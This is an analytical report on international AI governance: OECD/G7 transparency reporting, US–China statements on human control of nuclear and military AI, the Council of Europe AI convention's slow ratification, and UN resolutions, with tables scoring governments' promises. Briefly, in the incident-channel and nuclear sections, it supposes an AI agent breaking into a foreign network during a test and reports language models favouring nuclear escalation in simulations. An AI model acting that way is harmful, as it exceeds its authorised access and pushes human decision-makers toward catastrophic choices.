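In the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, Perset and Fialho Esposito drew "preliminary insights" from the first 20 reports. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises their ten main findings, mostly with words such as "many" and "most" rather than counts. Most organisations tell users when AI is involved, but few have adopted watermarks or similar tools. Companies that sell to consumers tend to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to businesses put the information in contracts, which the public cannot see. Larger technology firms use more advanced methods to evaluate risk and pay more attention to risks to society as a whole. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, based on the first 19 reports, adds that disclosure about training data is inconsistent.

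*The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study by independent researchers (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), reviewed the 24 reports available in late November 2025.

| Feature | Reports |
|---|---|
| Organisation size | 18 large, 3 medium, 3 with fewer than ten staff |
| Length | 9 to 60 pages |
| Subject | 13 on company-wide practice, 1 mainly on particular models, 10 on both |
| Viewpoint | 8 as developers, 6 as users of AI systems, 10 mixed or other |

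The reports are hard to compare because one company may describe a single model while another describes its whole management structure. Bogen and colleagues found that most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Some of the developers under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have.

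The Brookings Institution, which published the review, receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the reviewers now works for Amazon's cloud business. These ties are a reason to be more cautious about the review's praise for the scheme than about its criticisms.

### Does anyone check?

The OECD checks that an organisation is based in an eligible location, that it has answered every question and that its links work. It states that it "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The organisation must attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.

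The OECD (2025) announced in a press release that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. It based this claim on the developers' own reports.

The OECD can remove an organisation from its brand page for giving false information or acting inconsistently with its report. But the substance of reports is not routinely checked, so removal will probably happen only if a journalist, regulator or staff member exposes the problem first. Removal is also a small penalty, since the page is explicitly neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

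Organisations can also lose their place if they do not report at least every twelve months, but OpenAI's two reports came out more than 17 months apart, and SoftBank had not filed a second report 19 months after its first. The OECD was redesigning the questionnaire for part of that time, and when it announced version 2.0 it only "invited" organisations to update their reports annually.

A company that never joins loses only the publicity. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments could consider good reports when awarding contracts or funding. That would give companies a financial reason to take part, but also a reason to exaggerate, so someone would need to check their answers. Participants strongly oppose any ranking of the reports. They told the OECD that companies could be penalized for honest answers and discouraged from taking part. This is a fair concern, although a company with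 weak practices would have its own reasons to avoid a ranking.

### Does reporting change what companies do?

Supporters expect a common questionnaire to bring companies' practices closer together. Someone has to find out who is responsible for each risk to write even a voluntary report, and companies can copy good ideas from one another. Several participants told the OECD that writing a report had clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. These benefits are modest but plausible, though the organisations that described them had chosen to take part and had little reason to criticise the exercise.

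The opposing view is that companies mostly describe what they already do. The two reports above support this. OpenAI based much of its answer on a framework it adopted in 2023, and Anthropic referred readers to existing web pages. Hersey (2025) noted in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* that companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Where a law led to a practice, the company's G7 report only records it.

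So far the second view fits the evidence better. Bogen and colleagues asked organisations that had reported whether the process had encouraged internal changes, but their review doesn't give the number that said it had. Because 16 organisations have now reported twice, an analyst could run a better test by looking for practices that appear only in the 2026 reports and asking each company what prompted them. Even a description of existing practice has some value, because outsiders can later hold the company to it.

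### Smaller firms and version 2.0

The newcomers in 2026 include the legal research company Jus Mundi, the advertising company Criteo and RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. Their inclusion fits the OECD's aims for version 2.0. In an OECD (2026) press release, Deputy Secretary-General Yasushi Masaki said that a broader range of participants would "contribute to the adoption of AI", and that the simpler process would particularly help small and medium-sized firms. Encouraging adoption is a different purpose from monitoring the developers of the most advanced systems.

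It makes sense to include such firms because a safe model can still cause harm if a transport operator or hospital uses it badly, and the code covers the use of AI systems as well as their development. The first questionnaire suited many participants poorly. TELUS Digital, for instance, marked several sections as not applicable because it did not deploy advanced systems itself. Separate questions for each role should make the answers more relevant and easier to compare.

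But the total number of reports is now a weaker guide to what the companies that the code was mainly written for are doing. The total rose from 25 in the first round to 35 since version 2.0, while the number from developers in the table above stayed at five, with Cohere joining and Amazon dropping out. Bogen and colleagues recommended a separate, lighter questionnaire for organisations with limited capacity, so that expectations for the main one would not fall. Version 2.0 has broadened the scheme, but whether it has also weakened it depends on how much detail the largest developers now give. Their reports are therefore more useful to a forecaster than the total.

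### Scoring the promises

The governments made two commitments. This count excludes the eleven actions, which are requests to companies, and the code's statement that states must respect human rights law, which repeats an existing duty. It also excludes the leaders' instruction to their ministers to write a work plan, which was an internal step towards the same goals.

| Commitment | Class | What would break it | Lenient reader | Strict reader |
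|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop proposals for tools to monitor use of the code | Report | No proposals | Kept | Kept |
| Review and update the code "as necessary" | Procedure | Nothing, since governments can always call an update unnecessary | Impossible to judge | Impossible to judge |

The governments promised only to propose tools to help organisations stay accountable, and the OECD later built and ran one. That fulfils the promise, although a strict reader might object that a scheme without checks hardly counts as monitoring. The rate is therefore 1 ÷ 1, or 100 per cent, on both readings. This leaves out one commitment, and if governments had broken it, the rate would fall to 50 per cent.

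## Did the Biden–Xi nuclear statement change anything?

The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024 probably did not change how either country controls its nuclear weapons, since neither seems to have planned to let a machine decide when to use them. It did put both governments on record as opposing that. In 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. A US official also announced a broader understanding about AI in military decisions, but neither government has published a text.

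### Three accounts of one meeting

The United States and China published separate summaries of the Biden–Xi meeting in Lima rather than a joint text. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs first published *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). About three and a half hours later, a ministry spokesperson added more detail in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

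| Point | White House | China's main summary | China's later overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Leaders "affirmed the need" | Leaders "stressed the need" | Leaders "affirmed the need" |
| Dealing with the risks of AI and making it safer | Included | Absent | Included |
| Developing military AI prudently and responsibly | Included | Absent | Included |

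All three accounts contain the nuclear sentence in almost the same words. China's main summary does not indicate that Xi accepted the sentence on military AI, but the later overview lists it among the "common understandings" from the meeting. So both governments agreed to the military sentence, although China gave it less prominence.

In every account, the leaders affirm or stress a need to keep humans in control, but they do not promise to do so. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, nevertheless described the statement to journalists as an agreement.

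### What the sentence leaves open

The Lima sentence covers a leader's decision to use nuclear weapons but not the steps that lead up to it. Satellites and radars first pick up a possible attack. Software and analysts judge whether it is real, and officers prepare options for a response. The leader then chooses one, and the military sends out the order and carries it out.

AI could influence the decision to use nuclear weapons even if a human makes it. Suppose one system mistakes a satellite launch for a missile, and another ranks retaliation as the top option. A president with a few minutes to decide might approve it. A human would still have made the decision, as the statement requires, but on the basis of two machine errors.

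War on the Rocks (2026), an American online magazine on defence, describes several such risks. AI used for early warning could report a threat that does not exist, and AI used for advice could favour escalation. In simulated crises, some language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, have been more likely to recommend nuclear options. The magazine also mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during an American military operation against Iran. That incident did not involve a nuclear launch decision, so even full compliance with the Lima sentence would not have prevented it.

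Britain and France use broader wording, affirming a policy of keeping human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" extends the policy to at least some early warning, intelligence and advice. The policy does not rule out AI in those roles, but it requires people to stay involved.

### American and Chinese policy before and after Lima

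The United States already had a policy much like the British and French one. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed it to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence was therefore weaker than published US policy. In December 2024, a month after Lima, Biden signed a defence law stating that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

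Since then the American debate has moved to military AI in general. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human accountability and judgement as the armed forces adopt AI, but Congress has not passed them (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). On 30 September Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. The bills and the new command show that the United States plans to use more AI in its forces while the rules on human responsibility are still under discussion, but they do not show that it has loosened its control of nuclear weapons.

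China had warned about military AI well before Lima. In a position paper of 2021, it recognised that such systems could deepen strategic miscalculation, escalate conflicts and damage the global strategic balance. But a warning is not a commitment, and China seems to have been reluctant to make one. At Sullivan's briefing, a journalist pointed out that China had recently refused to sign a text from Seoul that ruled out using AI in nuclear launches. (That text came from a separate conference on military AI, not from the AI summit of May 2024.)

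When the journalist asked whether China's position had changed, Sullivan would not speak for Beijing, but he noted that the two countries did not have this agreement when their presidents met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. This is the best evidence that something changed in Lima. In a statement with the United States, China accepted a principle it had declined to accept in a larger group. It may have objected to other parts of the Seoul text, though, so its refusal does not prove that it opposed human control.

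There is much less evidence about the systems themselves. According to War on the Rocks, both countries are increasingly building AI into their military capabilities and decision-making, and its spread into nuclear command and early warning poses risks even if neither country ever hands AI the final decision. The extent of that spread is mostly secret, and published plans for AI in the armed forces contain little about any particular warning system.

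### What could an outsider observe?

A system that could order a nuclear launch without a person's decision would clearly break the Lima commitment. Outsiders would probably learn of one only through a leak, an accident or an announcement. A government might want its rivals to know about such a system, because it can't deter them if they don't know it exists, but it might also fear the diplomatic backlash from admitting to it.

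Published rules are easier to check. A government could state which functions AI may perform, who must confirm a warning before it reaches the leader, and how officers should handle advice from AI. Outsiders could not verify that the armed forces followed these rules, but they could see if a later version weakened them.

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that humans will oversee any AI in their command systems and that such systems will not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. It also asked them to report voluntarily on how they carry out those policies, as far as national security allows.

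The resolution quotes the Lima sentence and urges other countries to make similar declarations. Its central paragraph goes further and "demands" human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, including the equipment that carries warnings to leaders and orders to the forces. The drafters were worried about AI errors, people trusting machines too readily, and leaders having less time to think.

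Mexico proposed the resolution, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school.

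The American vote is weak evidence that the United States rejected the Lima principle. Britain and France also voted against the resolution, even though it cites their policy on human control. A nuclear-armed state could object to the word "demands", to the coverage of entire command systems, or to the opening claim that only total elimination of nuclear weapons is an absolute guarantee against their use. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US delegation's warning about "centralized control over a critical technology", but the delegation was explaining its vote on a separate, broader resolution about military AI. The votes show more clearly that the United States and China were unwilling to support a stronger version of what they had affirmed a year earlier.

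### Sullivan's case for a first step

Both countries could keep the Lima promise without changing what they were doing. Sullivan more or less conceded this when, asked about the danger, he said he did not believe there was "an imminent risk" of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI.

Sullivan defended the statement on other grounds, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). He saw a long-term danger if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in either field. He thought they had to begin with a basic principle, and that this one gave them a foundation for later work on AI safety and nuclear risk. Official nuclear arms talks had stalled by then, according to Dawn's *Xi says China ready to work with Trump administration for ‘smooth transition’*, so even a simple principle was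 more than the two countries had achieved elsewhere.

Sullivan was careful not to promise further steps. He told the journalists that these would depend on China and that Trump's team had given no assurance that it would implement the agreement.

Sullivan's argument is plausible but hard to test. The two countries did reach further agreements on AI, and China's account of a September 2026 meeting says that AI "must be kept under human control", which War on the Rocks considers an echo of Lima. The idea therefore survived a change of American president. But Biden and Xi had already agreed to work on AI risks at Woodside, a year before Lima, so their cooperation began before the nuclear statement. The later agreements may also have been a response to events more than to any earlier statement, since by 2026 AI was much more capable and its failures were more public. Sullivan's view would have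 better support if an official said that the Lima statement had made a later agreement easier to negotiate.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. AI became a larger part of the relationship over those months, and by September China was describing the AI talks as something the two countries could "continue".

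Shortly before the Washington meeting, US officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, compared AI to other cross-border activities and argued for more transparency between the two leading AI powers.

The governments again published different accounts of what their presidents had agreed. The American account includes two specific products, a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents, and a deadline for the next exchange, which "will occur by November 2026". The Chinese account, as quoted by War on the Rocks, refers to exchanging views on risks and benefits and jointly preventing misuse. Those goals are compatible with the American plans but much less specific. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"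 dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reports the November date, citing the White House.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. He also said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, in prepared remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

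Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and both sides mentioned this afterwards, but it may not count as the promised exchange. Neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting of the Dialogue, where officials could have compared testing methods as Bessent expected. If "by November" meant before the month began, any exchange was late, because news reports on 17 November still described the talks as due.

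### An understanding without a text

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding on military AI. He described it in several ways during the interview, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
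- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- No "major military operation" should be launched without a human being involved.

The same operation can satisfy one version and break another. If an officer launches a large operation and sends out a drone that chooses and attacks a target on its own, the officer's order satisfies the third version. The drone's attack breaks the first version, because no human was involved in choosing the target. It breaks the second only if one drone attack counts as a "major" action.

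"Involved" is just as vague. It could mean that a person chooses the target, approves a machine's choice, or has ten seconds to cancel an attack. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference but did not supply a text. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had urged the two countries to work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi's reported remark is consistent with what Bessent described but does not mention military decisions. The Lima sentence covers far less than the Shenzhen understanding but is much better documented, because both governments published it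 in nearly identical words within a day.

The Shenzhen understanding could still matter more if the governments wrote it down. Unlike the nuclear sentence, it concerns weapons that both countries are developing, and a clear rule could stop them from building or using some of those weapons. Bessent gave no sign that he expected this. He insisted that the understanding had nothing to do with competition and that the United States had to stay ahead in AI.

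### Confidence-building or arms control?

War on the Rocks argues that the agreements of September 2026 are not arms control. They do not restrain either country's development of AI or change the balance of power between them, and nobody can verify or enforce them. It suggests judging them instead as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps rivals take to share information or communicate so that neither starts or escalates a conflict by mistake. Sullivan drew a similar distinction in Lima between arms control, which deals with how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, and practices for avoiding miscalculation.

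The magazine takes its examples from the Cold War and its aftermath:

| Year | Measure | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Hotline between the US and the Soviet Union, after the Cuban Missile Crisis | The US used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 |
| 1972 | Agreement on incidents at sea | Intended to reduce the risk of naval crises |
| 1975 | Helsinki Final Act, negotiated at a European security conference | States renegotiated and expanded it, most recently in the Vienna Document of 2011 |
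| 1987 | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both countries | The two countries extended their role to cyber crises in 2013 |

These cases show that rivals can keep such arrangements going through bad periods. But a government can also withdraw easily, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. War on the Rocks also warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself, which would be true of a dialogue that led only to further talks.

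Like the hotline, the incident channel would let one government explain an alarming event before the other drew the wrong conclusion. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network during a test, for example, a prompt warning might persuade China that it was not under deliberate attack. But the United States would have to discover what its agent had done in time to send the warning, and China would have to believe it. The early hotline only had to carry messages between leaders in a crisis, whereas an AI channel also needs some agreement on which incidents are serious enough to report. The governments have not published one.

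The label "confidence-building measure" also suits the Dialogue, particularly if officials exchange testing methods. It suits the Lima sentence and the Shenzhen understanding less well. Both are about how a government uses its weapons, which is closer to arms control, but they have none of its inspections or counting rules. A confidence-building measure also normally gives each side new information, and these give none. "Unverified promises of restraint" describes them better. Calling them confidence-building measures would make them easier to count as successes, because it would shift attention from whether the armed forces obey them to whether the two governments are still talking.

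Some analysts want the two countries to negotiate arms control for AI. War on the Rocks is sceptical, partly because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 and the great powers show little interest in another. Cheating on an AI treaty would also be hard to detect. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same AI model can be used in a hospital or a military headquarters, and a government that revealed enough to prove its restraint might give away an advantage. These are good reasons to expect the two countries to communicate before they agree to limits, but they are not evidence that communication will lead to limits.

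### Scoring the promises

The table counts affirming a need as a commitment, which is generous to both governments. It also includes the Shenzhen understanding, although only one of the two governments has described its military content.

| Commitment | Class | What would break it | Lenient reader | Strict reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Lima) | Behavioural constraint | A system that could decide on a launch without a human | Kept | Impossible to judge |
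| Develop military AI prudently and responsibly (Lima) | Behavioural constraint | Nothing, since each government decides what is prudent | Impossible to judge | Impossible to judge |
| Hold an exchange on AI by November 2026 (Washington) | Procedure | No exchange by the end of that month | Kept | Partly kept |
| Form a channel for AI incidents (Washington) | Institution | Nothing, since there is no deadline | Impossible to judge | Impossible to judge |
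| Keep humans involved in military decisions (Shenzhen) | Behavioural constraint | Nothing yet, since there is no agreed text or definition of "major" | Impossible to judge | Impossible to judge |

On nuclear weapons, the lenient reader accepts the two governments' stated positions, while the strict reader needs outside confirmation, which secrecy rules makes impossible. The lenient reader also counts the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. The strict reader gives it half a mark because it was late on one reading of the deadline and there is no public evidence that the Dialogue itself met. The governments set no date for the incident channel, so anyone forecasting it will have to choose one.

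The lenient rate is 2 ÷ 2, or 100 per cent, with three commitments left out. The strict rate is ½ ÷ 1, or 50 per cent, with four left out. If the governments had broken every commitment left out, the rates would fall to 40 and 10 per cent.

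## Why is the Council of Europe AI convention not in force?

The Council of Europe's AI convention is not in force because it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. By late October 2026, only the EU, which is not a member state, had ratified it. Comparable conventions took between two and a half and five years to enter into force, so this one is not slow yet, but it has fewer ratifications than the fastest of them had at the same age.

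### What a party would have to do

According to the Council of Europe, parties to the convention must ensure that AI systems respect principles such as privacy, equality, transparency and reliability. They must also ensure that the systems' risks are assessed repeatedly and that the results are acted on. People affected by a system must be able to challenge its decisions and complain to an authority, and they must be told when they are dealing with an AI system.

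For example, a city council that uses software to decide who gets housing benefit would have to keep records of that use. A rejected applicant would have to be able to see enough of the records to contest the decision.

The convention does not prohibit any particular use of AI, although it lets national authorities ban or suspend one. It also does not single out the most capable models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the convention's risk rules cover AI systems in general rather than the capabilities of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions in that study negotiated or signed the convention, but this gave none of them a duty aimed at such models. Even if it were in force, the convention would do little about the severe risks that the Seoul ministers discussed.

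A government can exempt AI used for national security from the convention, such as when an intelligence service searches intercepted messages for terrorist plots. It must still make sure that the service respects international law and democratic institutions. The convention also excludes national defence, as well as research and development unless testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

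### The choice over private companies

Under Article 3, as reproduced on the Swedish legal website lagen.nu, each party "shall apply this Convention" to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For everything else that companies do with AI, a party only has to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. When it signs or ratifies, it must declare whether it will apply the convention's rules to companies directly or take other appropriate measures.

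By 23 October 2026, only three signatories had declared how they would cover companies under the convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Norway chose to apply the principles and duties to companies on the day the convention opened for signature, and the EU made the same choice when it ratified. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures but did not specify them.

*What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, calls this choice a "get-out clause" for the private sector. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects the exemptions for most private activity and for national security to limit the convention's effectiveness, though he thinks its flexible principles make it more robust.

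The criticism is mostly fair, because a government could argue that voluntary guidance for companies is an appropriate measure. But a party that did nothing about private AI would break the convention, and two of the three declarations so far go beyond the minimum. The clause also makes the convention easier to join, so the criticism doesn't explain why so few governments have ratified it.

### How the EU ratified without new rules for companies

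The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). In a declaration submitted that day, the EU said it would apply the convention to companies "through the implementation of" its AI Act, and that other EU laws might contribute.

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, five weeks before the convention opened for signature. The EU therefore promised to do what its own law already provided for. For example, a company in Lyon that sells software for ranking job applicants was already subject to the AI Act and gained no new duties from the ratification. DataGuidance's *CoE Convention on AI* (2024) had predicted that the convention would probably change little in the EU because the Act already largely matched it.

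The convention allows this approach because a party can comply by keeping suitable laws it already has. The EU could therefore follow through fully without the convention having any effect.

Ratification could make the EU's existing AI rules harder to abandon, even if it creates no new ones, but only once the convention enters into force. If the EU then weakened its AI Act too much, the law might fall below what the convention requires, and the EU would have to amend it again or give formal notice that it was leaving the convention.

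### Four ratifications short

The Dutch Treaty Database lists 21 signatories as of 23 October 2026:

- 15 Council of Europe members, all from outside the EU
- Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay
- the EU itself

The most recent signature was Albania's, on 15 June, which the Council of Europe (2026) also counted as the twenty-first.

The convention needs at least four more ratifications, and at most one of those can come from a non-member of the Council of Europe, such as Canada or Japan. Even if all four had arrived the day after the October count, the waiting period would have ended in late January, and the convention would have entered into force on 1 February 2027. It therefore cannot have been in force in 2026.

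Some websites wrongly report that the convention has enough ratifications to enter into force. For example, an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) said it would do so on 1 November 2025 and listed the UK, France and Norway as having ratified it. The UK and Norway have only signed it, and France has not signed it separately from the EU.

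The delay also keeps out countries that did not take part in the negotiations, which can join only once the convention is in force, according to the Council of Europe. ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* (2024) warned that a regional organisation's treaty might attract few countries beyond the mostly European and North American ones that negotiated it. All five signatories from outside Europe took part in the negotiations, but this does not confirm the warning, because countries that did not take part cannot join yet.

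### Why have other governments not ratified?

The simplest explanation is that ratification takes time. North Macedonia signed in May 2026. According to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција*, its next step is to analyse what ratification would involve and bring national law into line, with help from experts and civil society. The justice minister praised the convention for letting countries adapt its measures to their own legal systems, but the government still has to work out what to adapt.

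The EU took more than 20 months to go from signing the convention to ratifying it, although it already had a suitable law. The European Parliament had to consent, which it did by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, and the Council of the EU then had to give final approval (Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила*). A country that still has to write new rules could easily take longer.

Slow procedure is a convincing explanation for countries such as Albania and North Macedonia, which signed in 2026. It is less convincing for the eight countries other than the United States that signed on the opening day, since by October they had had more than two years to ratify. Norway had already settled its approach to private companies when it signed. Slow procedure can't be ruled out for these eight, but a lack of urgency is just as likely.

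Some countries may also have waited to see what the EU would do. Ten of the 15 member states that have signed have reason to follow it: seven are candidates for EU membership, and Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway apply much of the EU's single-market law. A government that expects to adopt the AI Act anyway can save effort by adopting it first and then ratifying the convention on that basis, as the EU did. If this is why they waited, several of them should ratify in the year or two after May 2026. None had done so by 23 October, but five months is too short to count as evidence against this explanation.

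The EU has also slowed the convention because none of its 27 countries has signed separately. They make up more than half of the Council of Europe's 46 members, but seem to be leaving the matter to the EU, whose ratification applies throughout its territory. The convention therefore gains one ratification instead of a possible 27, and that one does not count towards the three required from Council of Europe states. Unless EU countries ratify individually, those three have to come from the other 19 members, of which Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not signed.

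The American position probably matters less, because the convention can enter into force without the United States. The United States signed under Biden, and the Trump administration does not seem to have said what it will do about the convention. Ratification looks unlikely, since the administration has opposed international governance of AI elsewhere. In September 2026, for instance, the United States did not join 20 countries and the EU in calling for AI to remain under human oversight, according to The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*.

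American opposition could still discourage other governments, particularly those that worry about putting their own AI companies at a disadvantage. There is no direct evidence of this, and ten of the 21 signatories, including Canada, Japan and Switzerland, signed after Trump returned to office. This shows only that they were willing to sign, which requires much less of a government than ratifying. Canada also joined the September call, which asked UN members to explore creating a new international institution for AI, but it had still not ratified the AI treaty it signed in February 2025.

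### Jimoh's "expressive hard law"

Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer in Washington, has a more sceptical explanation. He calls the convention "expressive hard law", according to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. It is hard law in form because it is a treaty rather than a recommendation or a code of ethics, but for now it serves mainly as a signal because its institutions have not started work.

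He argues, according to Portfolio, that by signing, a government can say it supports the world's first binding AI treaty and defends human rights, without having to change its laws at once. Ratification adds little to that reputation but brings the convention closer to taking effect.

Once the convention is in force, a Conference of the Parties, made up of the parties' official representatives, would begin to meet. It could not impose penalties, but it would interpret the convention, monitor how parties carry it out and gradually develop shared expectations. Governments that see AI as a matter of industrial policy and national security may not want that, especially if their competitors have not accepted similar duties.

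Jimoh thinks that a signature has some value. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify. But this duty is narrow. It ends if the country makes clear that it will not join, and it would be hard to show that any single policy defeats a purpose as broad as protecting democracy.

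The record so far, with 21 signatures and one ratification, fits the argument, and the one party to ratify had the least to change. However, slow national procedures would have produced much the same record after two years. Every treaty also works mainly as a signal between signature and entry into force, so the cybercrime convention could also have been called a signal in 2003, the year before it entered into force.

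Reluctance to ratify is also hard to explain because the convention requires so little. If a government can satisfy it with existing laws and "other appropriate measures", ratification should be easy, and even a small gain in reputation might justify it. Concern about the Conference of the Parties partly explains the reluctance, because the Conference could interpret a light duty in ways that make it heavier. But that concern is also a reason to ratify early, since only parties will take part in interpreting the convention.

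The next few years should provide more useful evidence. If procedure is the main obstacle, countries that signed in 2024 should begin to ratify, whether or not they already have an AI law. If Jimoh is right, most signatories will not ratify, and the few that do will be those that have little to change. His argument would have more direct support if a minister admitted to holding back because of the Conference. Until then, it plausibly explains why governments might never ratify, but the delay so far can be explained without it.

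### Is the convention slow?

The table compares the AI convention with six other Council of Europe treaties. The dates for the trafficking convention come from the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications of Treaty 197* (2017), and the date the convention on violence against women opened for signature comes from WUNRN's *Council of Europe Convention on Prevention & Combating Violence Against Women* (2015).

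| Treaty | Opened for signature | Entered into force | Ratifications required | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | 28 January 1981 | 1 October 1985 | 5 | 4 years 8 months |
| Cybercrime | 23 November 2001 | 1 July 2004 | 5, including 3 members | 2 years 7 months |
| Human trafficking | 16 May 2005 | 1 February 2008 | 10, including 8 members | 2 years 8 months |
| Violence against women | 11 May 2011 | 1 August 2014 | 10, including 8 members | 3 years 2 months |
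| Manipulation of sports competitions | 18 September 2014 | 1 September 2019 | 5, including 3 members | 4 years 11 months |
| Data protection protocol | 10 October 2018 | Not by early 2025 | All parties to the 1981 convention or, from October 2023, 38 of them | Over 6 years |
| AI | 5 September 2024 | Not before February 2027 | 5, including 3 members | At least 2 years 4 months |

None of the other treaties took effect in less than two years and seven months. The AI convention will not reach that point until April 2027, so it is not yet slow by comparison. The median time for the five treaties that have taken effect is three years and two months. At that pace, the AI convention would enter into force around November 2027.

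The AI convention has been slower to gain ratifications than the cybercrime convention, which has the same condition for entry into force. The cybercrime convention had four ratifications in January 2004, from Albania, Croatia, Estonia and Hungary. At the same age, in October 2026, the AI convention had one, which was not from a member state. To meet the condition as quickly as the cybercrime convention did, it would have needed four more by about the start of 2027.

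The convention on manipulating sports competitions, which covers match-fixing, has the same condition but took almost twice as long to enter into force as the cybercrime convention, so a low threshold does not guarantee quick entry into force. The two conventions that needed ten ratifications both took less time than the sports convention, probably because more governments saw them as urgent.

The data protection protocol is a poor guide to how quickly a convention enters into force, because it amends an older treaty and needs far more ratifications. But it shows that governments can go years without bringing a Council of Europe text into force, even on a subject they have long regulated. The table also consists mostly of well-known conventions. Treaties that never attracted enough support are less likely to be well known, so the usual delay may be longer than these examples suggest.

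### Scoring the promises

Signing the convention does not commit a government to ratify it by any particular date, so a government that has signed but not ratified has not broken a commitment. The table covers the main duties that parties would take on.

| Commitment | Class | What would break it | Lenient reader | Strict reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the convention's principles to public authorities' use of AI | Behavioural constraint | A party with no rules that do so | Not yet due | Not yet due |
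| Address the risks of AI in private companies | Behavioural constraint | A party that takes no measures | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| Let people challenge AI decisions and complain about them | Procedure | A party with no way to complain | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| Assess and reduce risks repeatedly | Procedure | A party where nobody has to do so | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| Hold a Conference of the Parties | Institution | No Conference once the convention is in force | Not yet due | Not yet due |

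Both readers agree that none of the five commitments is due yet, so there is no rate to calculate. That includes the EU's duties, even though the EU has ratified the convention and has a law in place. A weakness of the rule is that commitments in a treaty that never enters into force would stay "not yet due" for ever and never count as failures. A forecaster therefore has to estimate separately whether the convention will enter into force by a given date, such as the end of 2027.

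## What followed from the UN General Assembly resolutions?

The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution led to a scientific panel, a preliminary report and a first Global Dialogue within eleven months. The two 2024 resolutions produced far fewer visible results. Neither requires governments to report what they do at home, so it is hard to tell whether any government acted on them.

### Two resolutions without national reporting

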